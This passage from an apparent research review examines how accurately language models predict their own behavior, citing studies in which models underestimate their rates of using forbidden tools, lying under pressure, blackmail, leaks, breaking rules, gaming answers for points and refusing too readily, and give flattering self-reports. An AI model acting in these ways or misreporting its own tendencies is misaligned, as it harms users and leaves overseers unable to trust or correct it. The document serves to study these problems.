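Report A understates every rate, but it ranks the subjects correctly and gets the relative sizes of the rates nearly right. An auditor who knew that this model reports about half its real rates could double the figures and be off by only 4 points on average. Report B is right on average and has the smaller error, but an auditor relying on it would check biology and arithmetic before law.

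Existing models do produce something like report A. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks. All of them overestimated their success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

For harmful behavior, the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study usually got both wrong. The table shows the average error in percentage points when a model had only a description of the situation. A negative number means the predicted rate was too low.

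| Behavior | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | −8 | +5 |
| Choosing a wrong answer for points | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking the airline's rules | −12 | −5 |
| Using forbidden tools | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | −33 | −17 |

Across these six behaviors, asking models about themselves lowered the predicted rate by 15 points (interval 11 to 19) compared with asking the general question. With the exact test questions, the difference was 9 points. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, the self question raised the prediction, so the models weren't just giving lower numbers about themselves. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons.

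Models often seem to answer "would you" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and the general question with an estimate of frequency. When six smaller models were asked about themselves, 72% of answers were exactly 0, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question changed. Naming the misconduct could make the denial stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose a wrong answer for points 75% of the time on average, but 0% once the description said that the test measured this.

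The general question was less biased than the self question, but its errors were no smaller. Across all nine behaviors, its mean absolute error was 27 points, compared with 25 for the self question. The general question errs in both directions, so its errors cancel out in the average. Blandfort and Pawar recommend it because of this lower bias. For the behavior of choosing a wrong answer for points, however, the self question was much closer to the truth on average.

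Models also tend to overstate their ordinary good behavior. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared the self-reported altruism of 24 models with their actual behavior. Self-reported altruism averaged 77.5%, while altruistic behavior averaged 65.6%.

If every model rated itself too favorably by the same amount, self-reports would still show which models have a tendency most strongly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by asking models about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and comparing their answers with human ratings of their replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation was 0.09. For caution, the habit that raters judged most reliably, it was −0.14. For verbosity it was 0.40, though the interval included zero. *Evaluating Alignment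 of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) looked within individual models and found that a higher self-rating didn't consistently go with more of the behavior, and for several traits went with less.

### Whether more capable models do better

Blandfort and Pawar compared the three more capable models with the six smaller ones on four tests: demographic bias, exam accuracy, abandoned answers and wrong answers chosen for points. They left out the other tests because some of the capable models almost never misbehaved in the long tasks.

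The correlation between self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for the capable models than for the smaller ones (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17). The study didn't detect a difference, but this doesn't show that the two groups are equally good, because the data are also compatible with an improvement of 0.15, which would be large next to the overall score of 0.04.

Before scoring the test data, the researchers decided to call the groups equivalent only if the whole interval lay within 0.05 of zero, a margin equal to a fifth of the score that models had reached with the exact questions. They could also have ruled out a meaningful advantage if the upper end had been below 0.05, but it was 0.17. Each entry's exam accuracy, used as a measure of capability, had a correlation of 0.48 with the quality of self-reports, but with only twelve entries this could easily be chance.

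Even a clear improvement might not reflect self-knowledge. The capable models' predictions from the exact questions fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as they fit the capable models' own behavior. Where reasoning improved a model's predictions about itself, it also improved that model's predictions about AI agents in general. The tests ran between June and August 2026, so the results don't cover models released since then.

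### Why the random weights were easier to report

These results seem to conflict with those for attribute weights. Plunkett and colleagues found correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 without training in self-report, and Atkinson and colleagues reached 0.83 with one model. Part of the difference comes from what the scores measure, since a model that could accurately report only the direction of its preferences could score well on attribute weights and badly on rates.

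The preferences also differ in how the models acquired them. Plunkett's team instilled each preference with 50 examples of the same kind of choice, and this training may also have stored a description of the preference in the model. A tendency to give in to users comes from much larger and more varied training, and no small set of examples defines it.

The reports also differ in how many situations they have to cover. Macbeth's choices between condos all depend on the same five weights, but how often a model gives in about law is a summary of many conversations, and its reasons for giving in may vary between them.

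Random weights also make general knowledge useless, as the untrained models' near-zero scores showed. The attribute-weight experiment therefore passes a version of the control that the predicted rates fail. The weight a model gives to ceiling height also doesn't make it look good or bad, so its report is unlikely to be skewed toward a flattering answer. General knowledge is enough to report fairly accurately on behavior that models share, so self-knowledge can add little. The same may be true of the ordinary tastes that Plunkett's team tested.

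Other studies suggest that more than one of these differences matters. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) examined 15 model variants, including some that fine-tuning had made harmful and some that further training had then corrected. The more often a variant chose harmful options when asked about its intentions, the more harmful it tended to be (rank correlation 0.90). Models can therefore report a broad tendency when fine-tuning has changed it. But reports that only separated harmful variants from harmless ones could reach a correlation of about 0.87, so this is weak evidence that models can report how strong the tendency is.

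Existing models do better when the question concerns a single prompt. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict things such as the fifth word of their reply or their choice in an ethical dilemma. Models generally predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced models' explanations of their answers with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more helpful for predicting their behavior.

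Researchers could help separate these explanations by fine-tuning a model to abandon correct answers at a randomly chosen rate for each subject, such as 70% in law and 10% in history, and then asking it for the rates. If it reported them accurately, the main obstacle for existing models would be that they didn't learn their tendencies from concentrated training. If it failed, the obstacle would more likely be the difficulty of summarizing behavior across many situations.

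Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for tracking how it differs from that picture. This would explain why the reports are stable, similar across models and about equally accurate for all of them. They also suggest that a model never computes its rate across situations while answering a single prompt. Both ideas remain hypotheses, because the study looked only at what the models wrote. To test the second, they propose training a probe to predict a model's rates from its activations as it answers. If the probe succeeded, the information would be present and the models would be failing to report it.
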